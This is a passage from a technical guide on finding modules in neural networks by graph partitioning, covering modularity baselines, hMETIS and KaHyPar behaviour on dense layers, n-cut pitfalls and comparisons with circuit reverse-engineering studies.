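A layered network is bipartite, because every connection joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. But using Barber's baseline this way is not enough. It still puts weight between, for example, the first layer and the fourth. A stricter version applies his formula to each weight matrix separately. For neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next:

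expected weight = (outgoing weight of i) · (incoming weight of j) / (total weight of the matrix)

All other pairs have an expected weight of 0. The table compares the three baselines on the six-layer network. The last column is for a version of the network with two modules that run through every layer, with 25% of the weight crossing between them.

| Baseline | Expected weight on impossible pairs | Modularity of the middle cut | Modularity of the two modules |
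|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Barber's, odd and even layers | 36% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Barber's, one matrix at a time | 0% | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The modules score higher than the middle cut only with the last baseline. With that baseline, every between-layer cut scores exactly 0, because each matrix is either entirely inside a group or entirely cut, and the same is true of its expected weight. On the 2-3-2 network, the modularity of the two groups is about 0.36 with or without this change of baseline, because there is no low-weight between-layer cut to correct for.

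The per-matrix baseline also keeps each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight, which the shuffle control doesn't, so a few neurons with unusually heavy connections are less likely to look like a module. Shuffling is still needed because a partitioner that searches for the highest modularity will find a positive value even in random weights. The trained network's best score therefore has to be compared with the best scores of its shuffles. The scores still depend on how each neuron's weights are scaled.

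Barber's algorithm for finding the groups also carries over to layers. It starts with the vertices of one kind in groups, moves each vertex of the other kind to the group where it adds most to the modularity, and then repeats with the two kinds swapped. In a layered network, an analyst could alternate between the odd and the even layers. Neurons within either set of layers have no connections to each other, so the best group for one doesn't depend on where the others go.

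*Module identification in bipartite and directed networks* suggests another way to get separate matrices. It represents a directed network as a bipartite one, in which each vertex appears once as a sender and once as a receiver. In a layered neural network, this makes each weight matrix a separate bipartite graph. A neuron's two copies can then end up in different groups, so the analyst has to decide how to combine the groups from different matrices.

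### Groups that have to span layers

Another option is to rule out between-layer cuts instead of changing the score. With a partitioner such as KaHyPar, this would mean setting a separate size limit for every layer. With spectral clustering, it means requiring the numbers assigned to each layer's neurons, weighted by their degrees, to add up to 0. This excludes the eigenvector that separated early layers from late ones, because it gives all neurons in a layer the same nonzero number. Any layer whose numbers aren't all 0 must then have neurons on both sides of a two-way split.

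Requiring every group to span all layers is a strong assumption about what modules look like. A group of neurons that detects edges in an image might occupy only the first two hidden layers, with the rest of the network using its output. A partitioner that had to meet this requirement would break the group up. The requirement can also be impossible to meet. The classifier has ten outputs, so 12 groups can't each contain one.

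Filan uses a less restrictive method in his thesis. Besides clustering whole networks, he clusters each layer using a graph of only that layer and the layers next to it. In a three-layer graph, cutting between layers doesn't give a low n-cut. If the two matrices have equal total weight, separating one outer layer from the rest gives an n-cut of 1.33, worse than the 1.0 for random halves. The drawback is that the method produces groups for one layer at a time and doesn't connect them into modules that span several layers.

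After clustering, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* splits each group by hidden layer before testing what the neurons do. One reason is that early and late layers represent different kinds of information, so a group might look special only because of its depth. Filan's thesis also splits groups by layer, and compares each part with random neurons from the same layer.

This makes the later tests fairer, but it can't fix a partition that follows the layers. If a group contains all 256 neurons of a hidden layer, the only set of 256 neurons from that layer to compare it with is the layer itself. Filan excludes groups that contain a whole layer from this kind of test.

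### Grouping neurons with similar connections

The methods described so far look for neurons that are strongly connected to each other. *Modular representation of layered neural networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) instead looks for neurons in the same layer that have similar connections to the layers around them. Layering causes no difficulty for this approach because it compares only neurons at the same depth.

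In the 2-3-2 network, we can compare hidden neurons by the cosine similarity of the magnitudes of their four weights, which is 1 when the two lists of magnitudes are proportional. The similarity is 0.99 for h1 and h2, 0.27 for h1 and h3, and 0.29 for h2 and h3. This groups h1 with h2, as before. With the signs included, the similarity of h1 and h2 is −0.99, so we must again decide whether neurons with opposite weights belong together.

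Groups of this kind aren't modules in the n-cut sense, because they have no internal connections and each adds 1 to the n-cut. To find modules from them, an analyst would have to treat each group as a single vertex, add up the weights between groups in adjacent layers, and partition the smaller graph. That graph has layers too, so the same precautions apply. Two neurons with similar connections may also just be duplicates. Filan warns that clustering tends to put redundant neurons together, which is less interesting than finding neurons that carry out different parts of a task.

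Reverse engineers use a very similar idea on circuits. The program DANA, by Albartus and colleagues, tries to recover registers, which are sets of flip-flops that together hold one value, such as a 32-bit number. The flip-flops in a register usually don't feed each other, so searching for dense connections would miss them. DANA works as follows:

1. It removes the gates between flip-flops and records only which flip-flops feed which others.
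2. It starts with every flip-flop in its own group.
3. It merges groups that have the same predecessor groups or the same successor groups. Other steps split groups, or merge those with the same number of predecessors or the same control signals.
4. It rejects any merger of flip-flops with different clocks, control signals or estimated stages.
5. It runs these steps in many different orders, chooses the final groups by a form of majority vote, and repeats the process until the result stops changing.

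Requiring a common stage is like comparing neurons only within a layer, except that DANA first has to work out the stages. Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs, including processors and encryption circuits, and used the names in the original designs to identify the correct registers. On most of the designs, it scored above 0.90 on two measures of agreement for which 1 is a perfect match. It scored lower on DES, an encryption circuit, at 0.85 and 0.49.

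DANA's main test can't distinguish the neurons in a dense layer, because they all have the same predecessors and successors. The program would merge each layer into a single group. A common alternative is to link any two vertices that share a neighbor, which is called projection, and then look for groups among those links. This has the same problem, because it links every neuron in a dense layer to every other. Barber warns that projection always loses information, and Arthur (2019), in *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, studies how it affects the groups that modularity finds.

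A test for identical predecessors merges all the neurons in each layer of a dense network, but it would merge almost none after heavy pruning. If pruning removes 90% of the weights in each matrix, a neuron in the second hidden layer keeps about 26 of its 256 incoming connections. Two such neurons would share two or three of these by chance, and they would almost never have exactly the same set.

The comparison has to measure degrees of similarity, either in how much two sets overlap or in the weights themselves. With real-valued weights, someone then has to decide how similar is similar enough, or how many groups to make. Albartus and colleagues criticize earlier reverse engineering methods for relying on thresholds that an analyst can't check on an unknown circuit, and they designed DANA to work without any. This is possible for circuits because a connection either exists or doesn't. For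 weights, shuffled networks can at least show how much similarity to expect by chance.

### Residual connections

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, aren't strictly layered. Each block computes an output from a running vector and adds it to that vector, so the output becomes part of the input to every later block. A neuron in the first block can therefore influence one in the tenth without acting through any neurons in between. These shortcuts are called residual or skip connections.

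An analyst can give each pair of neurons in different blocks an edge. Its cost could be the magnitude of the dot product between the weights with which the earlier neuron writes to the vector and those with which the later neuron reads from it. This ignores the normalization steps and the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, but it's enough to show how the graph changes. Take six blocks with one layer of neurons in each, and again spread the weight evenly within each pair of blocks:

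| Connections between blocks | n-cut of the middle cut | n-cut of random halves of every block |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent blocks only | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| All pairs, with the weight halving for each extra step | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| All pairs, with equal weight | 1.20 | 1.00 |

If connections are equally strong at every distance, cutting between layers no longer has the advantage of severing little connection weight. If nearby blocks have stronger connections, part of that advantage returns. How much depth could contribute to a partition therefore depends on how connection weight falls with distance, which needs to be measured first.

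ResNets, a type of convolutional network, have similar shortcuts. When a unit feeds several layers, Filan treats each input as a separate neuron. This keeps the graph simple, but a partitioner may put copies of the same unit in different groups.

The per-matrix baseline now needs one term for each pair of blocks instead of one for each pair of adjacent layers. The expected weight between neurons in the same block stays at 0. Every between-block cut then scores 0 again, regardless of how the weight depends on distance.

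## Run the partitioner under balance limits

With a graph and edge costs chosen, an analyst can run a partitioning program. hMETIS and KaHyPar both use the multilevel method, which has three phases:

1. Coarsening. The program repeatedly merges strongly connected vertices until only a small hypergraph remains.
2. Initial partitioning. It divides the small hypergraph into groups.
3. Refinement. It undoes the merges in stages and, at each stage, moves vertices between groups to reduce the cut.

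Moving one vertex of the small hypergraph moves many vertices of the original, so the program can make large changes early and small corrections later. Each phase works well on circuits for reasons that mostly don't hold for dense networks.

### Merging needs a clear favorite

KaHyPar visits the vertices in random order and merges each with the neighbor that has the highest rating. As in the clique expansion, each p-pin net that two vertices share adds ω(e) / (p − 1) to their rating. In c17, gates 19 and 23 share a two-pin net, so their rating is 1. Gates 16 and 23 share only a three-pin net and have a rating of 0.5.

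Suppose the program first merges gate 10 with 11 and gate 19 with 23. In the smaller hypergraph, gate 22 has its highest rating with {10, 11} and gate 16 with {19, 23}. Merging again gives {10, 11, 22} and {16, 19, 23}, which is the best split. But if the program visits gate 16 first, it finds four neighbors with a rating of 0.5 and may merge gate 16 with gate 22, which is on the other side of the best split.

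Coarsening therefore works best if most vertices have one or a few clearly strongest neighbors, as cells in a circuit often do. A cell's ratings with all its neighbors add up to its number of nets, about 4 in IBM01, so a neighbor on a two-pin net accounts for about a quarter of the total.

In the dense classifier's hypergraph, a hidden neuron has its highest ratings with the other neurons in its layer. These ratings are all equal, so KaHyPar would merge neurons within each layer at random. It might merge them even before coarsening begins. Schlag and colleagues describe a preliminary step that merges vertices belonging to nearly the same nets, which KaHyPar uses when the median net has at least 28 pins. The classifier's median net has 257 pins, and two neurons in the first hidden layer share 784 of the 786 nets that contain either of them.

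The weighted graph does distinguish between neighbors, because the rating is the edge cost, but the strongest neighbor may not stand out. If the weights follow a bell curve, the heaviest of the 1,040 connections of a neuron in the first hidden layer has a magnitude of about 3.5 standard deviations, and the next about 3.2. The heaviest carries 0.4% of the neuron's total weight, or 1.6% after pruning the smallest 90% of connections. Trained weights may be less even, so it is worth computing the heaviest connection's share before relying on the merges.

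### How the programs treat very large nets

To save time, KaHyPar ignores nets with more than 1,000 pins when it rates pairs of vertices, though it still counts them in the cut. This does little harm in a circuit, where such nets are rare and are weak evidence of which cells belong together.

The classifier's nets are within this limit, but in a dense network whose layers all had 1,000 or more neurons, every net would exceed it. No two neurons would then have a rating, so coarsening would stop immediately unless the preliminary step had already shrunk the nets.

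Karypis and colleagues describe a different shortcut in GMetis, an earlier program that replaced each net with a clique and then randomly dropped many of the clique's edges. Randomly dropping edges from a weighted network would be as likely to remove heavy connections as light ones. An analyst should check a partitioner's settings for limits like these before running it on a dense network.

### Dividing the small hypergraph

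hMETIS makes several initial partitions, some of them random. It makes others by starting from a random vertex and adding its neighbors, then their neighbors, until the region holds half of the vertices. Karypis and colleagues used ten initial partitions and dropped those with a cut more than 10% worse than the best. KaHyPar runs nine simple methods 20 times each.

Growing a region makes sense if nearby vertices tend to belong together. In the dense classifier, a region that starts from one input takes in the whole first hidden layer in one step. The next step adds every other input and the whole second hidden layer, so the region then contains 1,296 of the 1,818 neurons. Its growth gives some information about depth but none about which neurons within a layer belong together.

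Coarsening may also fail to shrink the hypergraph. KaHyPar stops coarsening at 160 vertices per group, which is 320 vertices for two groups and 1,920 for 12. The classifier has fewer than 1,920 neurons, so with 12 groups the main coarsening phase would do nothing. KaHyPar would still merge neurons while making its initial partition, because it makes that partition by repeatedly dividing the hypergraph in two.

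### Fiduccia–Mattheyses refinement

Both programs refine partitions with versions of the Fiduccia–Mattheyses (FM) heuristic. The gain of a vertex is the amount by which the cut shrinks if the vertex moves to the other side:

gain(v) = ω(nets in which v is the only pin on its side) − ω(nets that lie entirely on v's side)

Moving v removes the nets in the first term from the cut and adds the nets in the second. FM moves the vertex with the highest gain that the balance limit allows, locks it so that it can't move back, and updates the gains of its neighbors. It continues even when the highest gain is zero or negative, since a move that doesn't reduce the cut may make possible a later one that does. At the end of the pass, it returns to the best partition it found.

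Putting gates 10, 11 and 19 of c17 on the left and gates 16, 22 and 23 on the right cuts nets 10, 11 and 19.

| Gate | Nets rescued | Nets newly cut | Gain | Gain after gate 19 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | none | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 19 | 19 | none | +1 | locked |
| 16 | 11 | 16 | 0 | −1 |
| 22 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 19 | 16 | 0 | −2 |

Gate 19 moves to the right, which leaves two gates on the left and four on the right. To restore the balance, a gate must move left, and gate 22 has the highest gain on the right. Moving it gives the best split, with two cut nets. The example needs some slack in the balance limit during the pass, because requiring three gates on each side at all times would forbid every move.

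### Why refinement has no direction in a dense layer

A net affects a gain only if one side of the partition holds at most one of its pins. This is common in circuits, where most nets have two or three pins. If a partition splits every layer of the dense classifier evenly, a net that feeds a hidden layer has 128 readers on each side, and even a net that feeds the ten outputs has five on each side. Every neuron therefore has a gain of zero.

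FM would have to move 127 neurons of one hidden layer to the same side before a net feeding that layer affected any gain, and nothing guides it toward those moves. In practice, it would stop long before then. hMETIS has a faster version of FM that ends a pass when the number of consecutive unsuccessful moves reaches 1% of the number of vertices, or 18 for the classifier. KaHyPar stops after about log₂ n moves, or 11 for the classifier, if the average gain is zero. Schlag and colleagues added this rule because zero gains are likely in hypergraphs with many large nets.

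Pruning 90% of the weights hardly helps, because most nets still have over 20 pins. Only the neurons in the last hidden layer, which keep about one output each, would have nets small enough to guide refinement.

hMETIS also has a method for large nets, which moves all of a net's pins on one side together. In the classifier this means moving 128 neurons. Starting from equal halves, the larger side would then have 1,037 neurons, more than the 999 that a 45% to 55% limit allows. If the limit were loose enough, the move would put a whole layer on one side, a step towards a between-layer cut.

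On the weighted graph, every edge affects a gain:

gain(v) = weight of v's edges to the other side − weight of v's edges to its own side

In the 2-3-2 network, suppose h2 starts in the group of x2, h3 and y2. Its edges to x1 and y1 have a total weight of 1.4, and its edges to x2 and y2 total 0.3. Its gain is therefore 1.1, so moving it lowers the cut from 1.9 to 0.8. This is another reason to prefer the weighted graph for dense networks.

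Zien, Chan and Schlag (1997), in *Hybrid Spectral/Iterative Partitioning*, suggest eigenvectors as a different guide for partitioning hypergraphs. Their program uses them to create initial partitions, to choose between moves with equal gains and to escape from partitions that no single move improves. The eigenvectors choose a move in a circuit only when gains are tied. In an evenly split dense network, all moves have equal gains, so the eigenvectors would choose every move, and the analyst might as well use spectral clustering directly.

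### Gains that are not whole numbers

FM is fast partly because it sorts vertices into buckets, one for each possible gain. A cell in IBM01 has at most 39 pins, so with unit net weights its gain lies between −39 and 39, and 79 buckets are enough. The program takes the next vertex from the highest non-empty bucket without comparing all the gains.

Real-valued weights don't fit into such buckets. The *hMETIS* manual (Karypis and Kumar, 1998) specifies that net weights must be integers, so an analyst would have to multiply the network's weights by a constant and round them. If the average weight becomes 50, the gain of a neuron with 1,040 connections can range from about −52,000 to 52,000, which requires over 100,000 buckets for 1,818 neurons. A smaller constant reduces the number of buckets but rounds more weak connections to zero.

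KaHyPar instead uses priority queues, which take slightly longer per move but can order items by any numerical value, not just small integers. Real-valued gains also help by making exact ties rare.

### Time and memory as layers get wider

Karypis and colleagues report that hMETIS's running time grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph. For a circuit, that size is roughly the number of gates. The dense classifier has one seventh as many vertices as IBM01 but eight times as many pins, and its pin count grows faster than its neuron count.

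The table shows how the work grows if every layer of the classifier, including the inputs and outputs, doubles in width. The last column is for a circuit whose number of gates doubles while its nets stay the same size.

| Task | Depends on | Classifier | Wider network | Larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the graph | Connections | 400,000 | 4 times | 2 times |
| One FM pass on the weighted graph | Connections | 400,000 | 4 times | 2 times |
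| Rating all pairs that share a net | Sum of squared net sizes | 103 million | 8 times | 2 times |
| One step of an eigenvector calculation | Connections | 400,000 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Computing all eigenvectors | Cube of the number of vertices | 6 billion | 8 times | 8 times |

The counts for the classifier are proportional to the work, not exact numbers of operations. For the same rating step, the count on IBM01 is about 340,000, roughly 300 times smaller than on the classifier.

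Spectral clustering with 12 groups needs only 12 eigenvectors, which a solver finds by repeatedly multiplying the graph's matrix by a vector. The number of repetitions depends on how far apart the eigenvalues are, and it can be large when a network has no clear groups. Neither method is slow on the classifier, and both need about four times as much work per pass or step when its layers double in width. The shuffle control adds more work because it requires partitioning 50 shuffled versions of every network as well as the original.

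The choice between the methods depends more on what each can take into account. Spectral clustering solves its relaxed problem exactly, while FM is sensitive to its starting point. But Zien and colleagues point out that limits on group size are hard to include in a spectral method. They cite earlier results in which spectral methods' balanced two-way partitions of circuits were 4% worse than those from plain FM and 18.8% worse than those from more advanced versions of FM.

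### What balance means without a chip

On a chip, the balance limit comes from area or capacity. hMETIS takes a number b and keeps each half between (50 − b)% and (50 + b)% of the total. It applies the limit every time it divides a group, so the differences build up. With b = 5, two groups hold 45% to 55% each, but four groups can hold about 20% to 30% each.

Tighter balance limits increase the number of nets cut, even in circuits. Caldwell and colleagues ran hMETIS on IBM01 with actual cell areas. A single start cut 255 nets on average when each half had to hold 45% to 55% of the area, and 267 when the range was 49% to 51%. One reason is that large cells can't move without breaking a tight limit.

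The size of a neural module isn't known in advance, so a balance limit can hide the module. Suppose a network consists of two completely separate modules, one with 30% of every layer and the other with 70%, and that connections are equally strong everywhere inside each module. The correct partition separates the modules and cuts no connections. If the partitioner has to halve every layer, its best option is to group the small module with 20% of each layer from the large one. This cuts 34% of the total weight, not far from the 50% that a random partition cuts. An analyst who saw only this result might conclude that the network was barely modular.

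It's also unclear what to balance. The inputs make up 43% of the classifier's neurons but have only 25% of the connection ends. The first hidden layer has 14% of the neurons and 33% of the connection ends. Each neuron could reasonably have a weight of 1 or a weight equal to its degree, and the two choices allow different partitions.

Running the partitioner with several limits, say from 50–50 to 10–90, shows how the cut changes. In the example, the cut would drop to zero once the limit allowed 30–70, and a looser limit wouldn't improve it. That sudden drop hints at the sizes of the parts, which a gradual fall would not do.

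When there are many groups, the analyst should also work out whether the limit implies a minimum size, because the formula of Schlag and colleagues restricts only the largest group. With 12 groups and ε = 3%, no group of the classifier can exceed 156 neurons, so every group must have at least 102. With ε = 10%, the maximum is 167, so eleven groups could hold all but one of the neurons, leaving one for the twelfth.

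### Why n-cut allows tiny groups

Spectral clustering replaces the strict limit with the volumes in the n-cut formula, which penalize unequal groups only mildly. For the same cut weight, a 30/70 split of the volume has an n-cut 19% higher than an even split. A 10/90 split has an n-cut 2.8 times as high as an even split, and a 1/99 split 25 times as high. But the penalty multiplies the cut weight, so it becomes negligible when almost no weight leaves a small group.

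If two neurons are joined by an edge of weight 1 and their other edges have a total weight of 0.02, the pair has a volume of 2.02. Making the pair a group therefore adds 0.02 / 2.02 ≈ 0.01 to the n-cut. If a network of 1,818 neurons has eleven such pairs, spectral clustering can make each pair a group and put the other 1,796 neurons in a twelfth. The n-cut is then about 0.11 on a scale that goes up to 12, which is an excellent score even though almost the whole network is left undivided.

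Filan and colleagues had this problem with L2 regularization. Some networks had an n-cut near zero, apparently because the clustering had separated small groups that were effectively disconnected from the rest. They thought these low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

Their diagnosis is plausible, but retraining selects networks by the quantity under study, so the published L2 averages describe only the selected networks. It would be better to keep every network, remove the nearly disconnected groups, and cluster what remains. The shuffles can contain tiny groups too, so they would need the same treatment.

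### The strange results with L1 regularization

L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights close to zero and leaves a few large ones. Filan and colleagues found that L1 regularization made trained classifiers look far less modular than their shuffles, especially after pruning. The table shows average n-cuts with 12 groups, and the spread is the standard deviation among a network's shuffles.

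| Dataset and training | Trained | Shuffled | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pruned, no regularization | 8.88 | 9.18 | 0.03 |
| MNIST, pruned, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, L1 without pruning | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, pruned, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned, L1 | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0.23 |

The largest change is in the shuffles, whose n-cut falls from 9.18 to 2.72 on MNIST. Tiny groups could explain this drop too, this time in the controls. When L1 has left only a few large weights in each layer, shuffling scatters them at random. Some land between two neurons that have no other large weights, and those two neurons form an isolated pair.

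A rough calculation shows how many pairs to expect. Suppose the large weights fall at random and each of the N neurons has d of them on average. A large weight forms an isolated pair if neither of its neurons has another, so the expected number of pairs is

(N · d / 2) · e^(−2d)

With 1,818 neurons, this gives about 123 pairs for d = 1, 33 for d = 2 and 7 for d = 3. Two large weights per neuron would give more than enough pairs for eleven tiny groups. The many small weights keep the n-cut above zero. The wide spread among the shuffles also fits this explanation, since the number of pairs and how isolated they are would vary by chance.

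Training should leave few isolated pairs. A large weight into a neuron with no large outgoing weights barely affects the output but still adds to the L1 penalty, so training shrinks it. The remaining large weights should form continuous paths from the inputs to the outputs, and shuffling breaks those paths.

The trained network's n-cut is 10.06, close to the 11 of random groups, and tiny groups in the shuffles don't explain why it is so high. The network's large weights may form a single core that is hard to divide, or the clustering may have used most of its groups for neurons with only tiny weights left. Such neurons hardly affect the network, but a group of them can add almost 1 to the n-cut because the formula divides by the group's own volume. Filan and colleagues don't report group sizes, so their scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

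L1 doesn't always have this effect. Filan and colleagues also trained networks with two inputs and 512 outputs to compute 512 polynomials. With L1 and pruning, the trained networks had an average n-cut of 6.67 and their shuffles 8.47, so the trained networks scored lower, as usual. Shuffles can also have low scores without L1. For a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization or pruning, the shuffles averaged 3.82 and the trained networks 8.19.

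If isolated pairs are the cause, the MNIST result is not evidence that L1 makes networks less modular, because it would be comparing a real partition of the trained network with a few isolated pairs in its shuffles.

### Checking sizes and stability

An analyst can detect most of these problems by recording more than the n-cut:

- For each group, list the number of neurons, the share of the total volume and the group's own term in the n-cut. With 12 groups, the average share is 8.3%. A low n-cut that comes mostly from groups with well under 1% each says little about the rest of the network.
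- Remove groups that are nearly disconnected, along with neurons whose total weight is negligible, then cluster again. Use the same thresholds for the trained network and its shuffles, and try more than one threshold, since any particular value is arbitrary.
- Repeat the partitioning with different random seeds. Karypis and Kumar show ten runs of hMETIS on IBM03, another circuit in the ISPD98 suite, with between 956 and 1,142 cut nets. Spectral clustering varies less, but its k-means step starts from random positions. Filan and colleagues used the best of 10 starts for small networks and of 100 for large ones, where the clustering was less stable.
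- Compare the groups from different seeds as well as their scores. In the grid described earlier, moving the dividing line leaves the score the same but changes the groups. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two partitions agree on whether a pair of neurons belongs together. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the trained network's groups are no more repeatable than those of its shuffles, the boundaries between them are probably arbitrary.
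- Vary the number of groups. The n-cut rises with the number of groups even if the network stays the same, so only the comparison with shuffles is informative.

Filan and colleagues' results for pruned MNIST classifiers show what varying the number of groups can reveal. The table omits results for partitions into two groups, which probably followed the layers.

| Groups | Trained | Shuffled | Gap | Gap with dropout |
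|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2% | 10% |
| 7 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.14 | 7.40 | 4% | 10% |
| 12 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 3% | 10% |

The gap is how far the trained n-cut lies below the shuffled one. A network with seven distinct modules should have its largest gap at or near seven groups. Here the gap hardly changes as the number of groups varies, particularly with dropout. The trained weights make the network somewhat easier to divide at every scale, but no number of groups stands out in the scores as the right one.

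## Test whether the groups are real modules

A group of vertices can be well separated from the rest of a graph without having a recognizable function. Groups found in a test circuit can be checked against the designer's modules, but neural networks rarely have such a reference, so researchers use indirect tests. They compare trained networks with shuffled ones, train networks on tasks that should have separate parts, or remove groups of neurons and measure the damage.

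### Scoring a circuit against its design

To test a partitioner on a known circuit, an analyst records which module each gate came from, flattens the netlist, and runs the partitioner without the module labels. The analyst then compares the partitioner's groups with the original modules.

Purity is a simple measure for this. Label each recovered group with the module that supplies most of its gates, then find the share of all gates whose own module matches their group's label. The adjusted Rand index, introduced in the previous section, compares pairs of gates instead. The two can disagree badly, as in this example of 12 gates from three modules of four:

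| Recovered groups | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| The three modules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One gate in the wrong group | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Two modules merged | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Every module split in half | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Every gate alone | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Purity never penalizes splitting, so a purity score means little without the number of groups.

Both measures count every gate equally, so they favor large, regular blocks. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that circuitry operating on whole words, such as adders and register files, has repeating patterns that make it easy to find, and that it can make up most of a chip's gates. The control logic has few gates but probably holds more of the information an analyst wants. If it makes up 5% of the gates, a partitioner can misplace all of it and still have a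 purity of 0.95.

The analyst also has to choose which level of the design to compare the groups against. A processor contains an arithmetic unit, which contains adders, so a partition that recovers the adders perfectly will score poorly against the processor's main blocks. Choosing the level after seeing the groups would inflate the score.

### Netlist clustering studies

In *Reverse Engineering of Cryptographic Cores by Structural Interpretation through Graph Analysis* (2018), Werner, Lippmann and colleagues partition by modularity. According to Azriel and colleagues, every gate starts in its own group, and the program repeatedly makes the merger that raises modularity most. Edge weights depend on the type of signal (clock, reset, enable, select or other), the signal distance, and how many shortest paths run through the edge. An analyst then visually inspects the resulting graph.

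The method also has a parameter γ that controls the size and number of groups, which Werner and colleagues adapt for each case study. Such a parameter usually multiplies the expected share in the modularity formula. In that form, the two groups in the 2-3-2 network score 0.867 − 0.509γ. Below γ = 0.27, a single group containing the whole network scores higher than the two groups. Above γ = 2.4, seven separate neurons score higher. With a known design, one can try values until the groups look right, but this isn't possible with an unknown chip. A fair test would choose γ on some circuits and measure the score on others.

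Cakir and Malik (2018) address an easier problem in *Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs*. They want to find malicious changes that a manufacturer may have made to a chip, so they already have the intended design. Their program infers where each high-level block of that design is in the untrusted netlist. It therefore starts with the number of blocks and their expected contents, which a partitioner working from connections alone does not have.

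Published accuracy scores can fall sharply on larger circuits. Meade and colleagues' program RELIC compares the logic feeding different cells, on the theory that bits of the same word have similar logic and control registers don't. Azriel and colleagues report that RELIC identified control registers with 80% to 100% accuracy on small benchmark circuits. Brunner and colleagues later tested a faster version on real designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates, and its accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 100%. Both versions depend heavily on user-set parameters, so their accuracy on an unknown netlist is hard to predict.

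Results like these are hard for outsiders to check. Karadağ and colleagues found 30 public artifacts, such as programs and datasets, among the 187 publications in their survey, and tried to use each one without help from its creators. They reproduced the key results of seven of the 18 papers that had working tools and testable results. Most failures came from missing materials, such as the test netlists or the program that calculated the score. They could not reproduce the results of DANA, the register-recovery program that scored above 0.90 on most of its test designs. Its scores may still be correct, but they have not been independently confirmed.

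According to the survey, the research groups of Cakir, Weber, Couch and Werner partition netlists on the assumption that modules are densely connected inside. The survey lists no public artifacts for their clustering papers.

### Dense groups and design modules can differ

Azriel and colleagues write that density-based partitioning depends on a good correlation between a circuit's functional grouping and the density of its graph, and that this correlation "is yet to be proven". It is easy to construct a circuit where the correlation fails.

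Take a unit that reads two 32-bit numbers and either adds them or computes the AND of each pair of bits. The designer writes two modules, an adder and an AND block. In a simple adder, each bit position passes one carry signal to the next. Leaving aside the logic that chooses between the two results, there are two natural ways to divide the unit:

| Division | Nets cut |
|---|---|
| Adder from AND block | 64 |
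| Bits 0–15 from bits 16–31 | 1 |

The adder and the AND block both read all 64 input bits, so separating them cuts 64 nets. Splitting the unit by bit position cuts only one carry wire. A partitioner that minimizes the cut will therefore return two half-width slices, each containing part of both modules. This division is good for laying out a chip, but an analyst looking for the designer's modules would have to put the slices back together.

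Optimization causes a different problem by merging duplicate gates from different modules. Suppose the designer of c17 had written one module for each output. The first output needs gates 10, 11, 16 and 22, and the second needs gates 11, 16, 19 and 23. Written separately, the modules have eight gates in total and share only external inputs. Synthesis software then merges the two copies of gate 11 and the two copies of gate 16, which leaves the six gates of c17. The best partition puts gate 11 with the first output and gate 16 with the second, but both gates belong to both modules. Since a partition puts each gate in exactly one group, no partition of the optimized circuit is fully right.

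Testing on the eight-gate version would make a partitioner look better than it is. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers in their field had evaluated some methods this way, on netlists whose logic the software had not merged across module boundaries. They also note that almost all methods assume an error-free netlist, although recovering one from images of a chip introduces errors. Feedback can also blur module boundaries. In real designs, the control logic and the data circuitry often belong to one large loop, but several methods assume that the control logic forms a small, separate loop.

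### Twelve groups against shuffled networks

For neural networks, the main evidence on connections comes from Filan and colleagues' comparisons with shuffled networks. Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of groups, gives the average share of edge weight that leaves a group. For equal random groups, this share would be about 92%.

Besides the classifier with four hidden layers, they tested several convolutional networks. The small one has three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of larger image classifiers. Other researchers trained the ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 networks below on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column is the Z-score, written as positive when the trained network has the lower n-cut.

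| Network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% | 4 |
| MNIST classifier, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% | 10 |
| MNIST classifier, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% | 23 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% | 84% | −11 |
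| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% | 66% | 8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% | about 60 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% | 5 |

A statistically significant gap does not necessarily mean that the groups are strongly separated. ResNet-50 has by far the most significant gap in the table, but its n-cut is only 1.4% below the shuffled average. Its shuffles have almost identical n-cuts, so even a tiny difference is significant. VGG's gap is much less significant, but its n-cut is 21% below the shuffled average.

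A low n-cut doesn't have to come from training either. Inception-V3 keeps three quarters of its weight inside groups, but so do copies with shuffled weights, and training accounts for only the last 1%. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the network's modular architecture. Its blocks have parallel branches, and shuffling the weights within a layer doesn't remove them.

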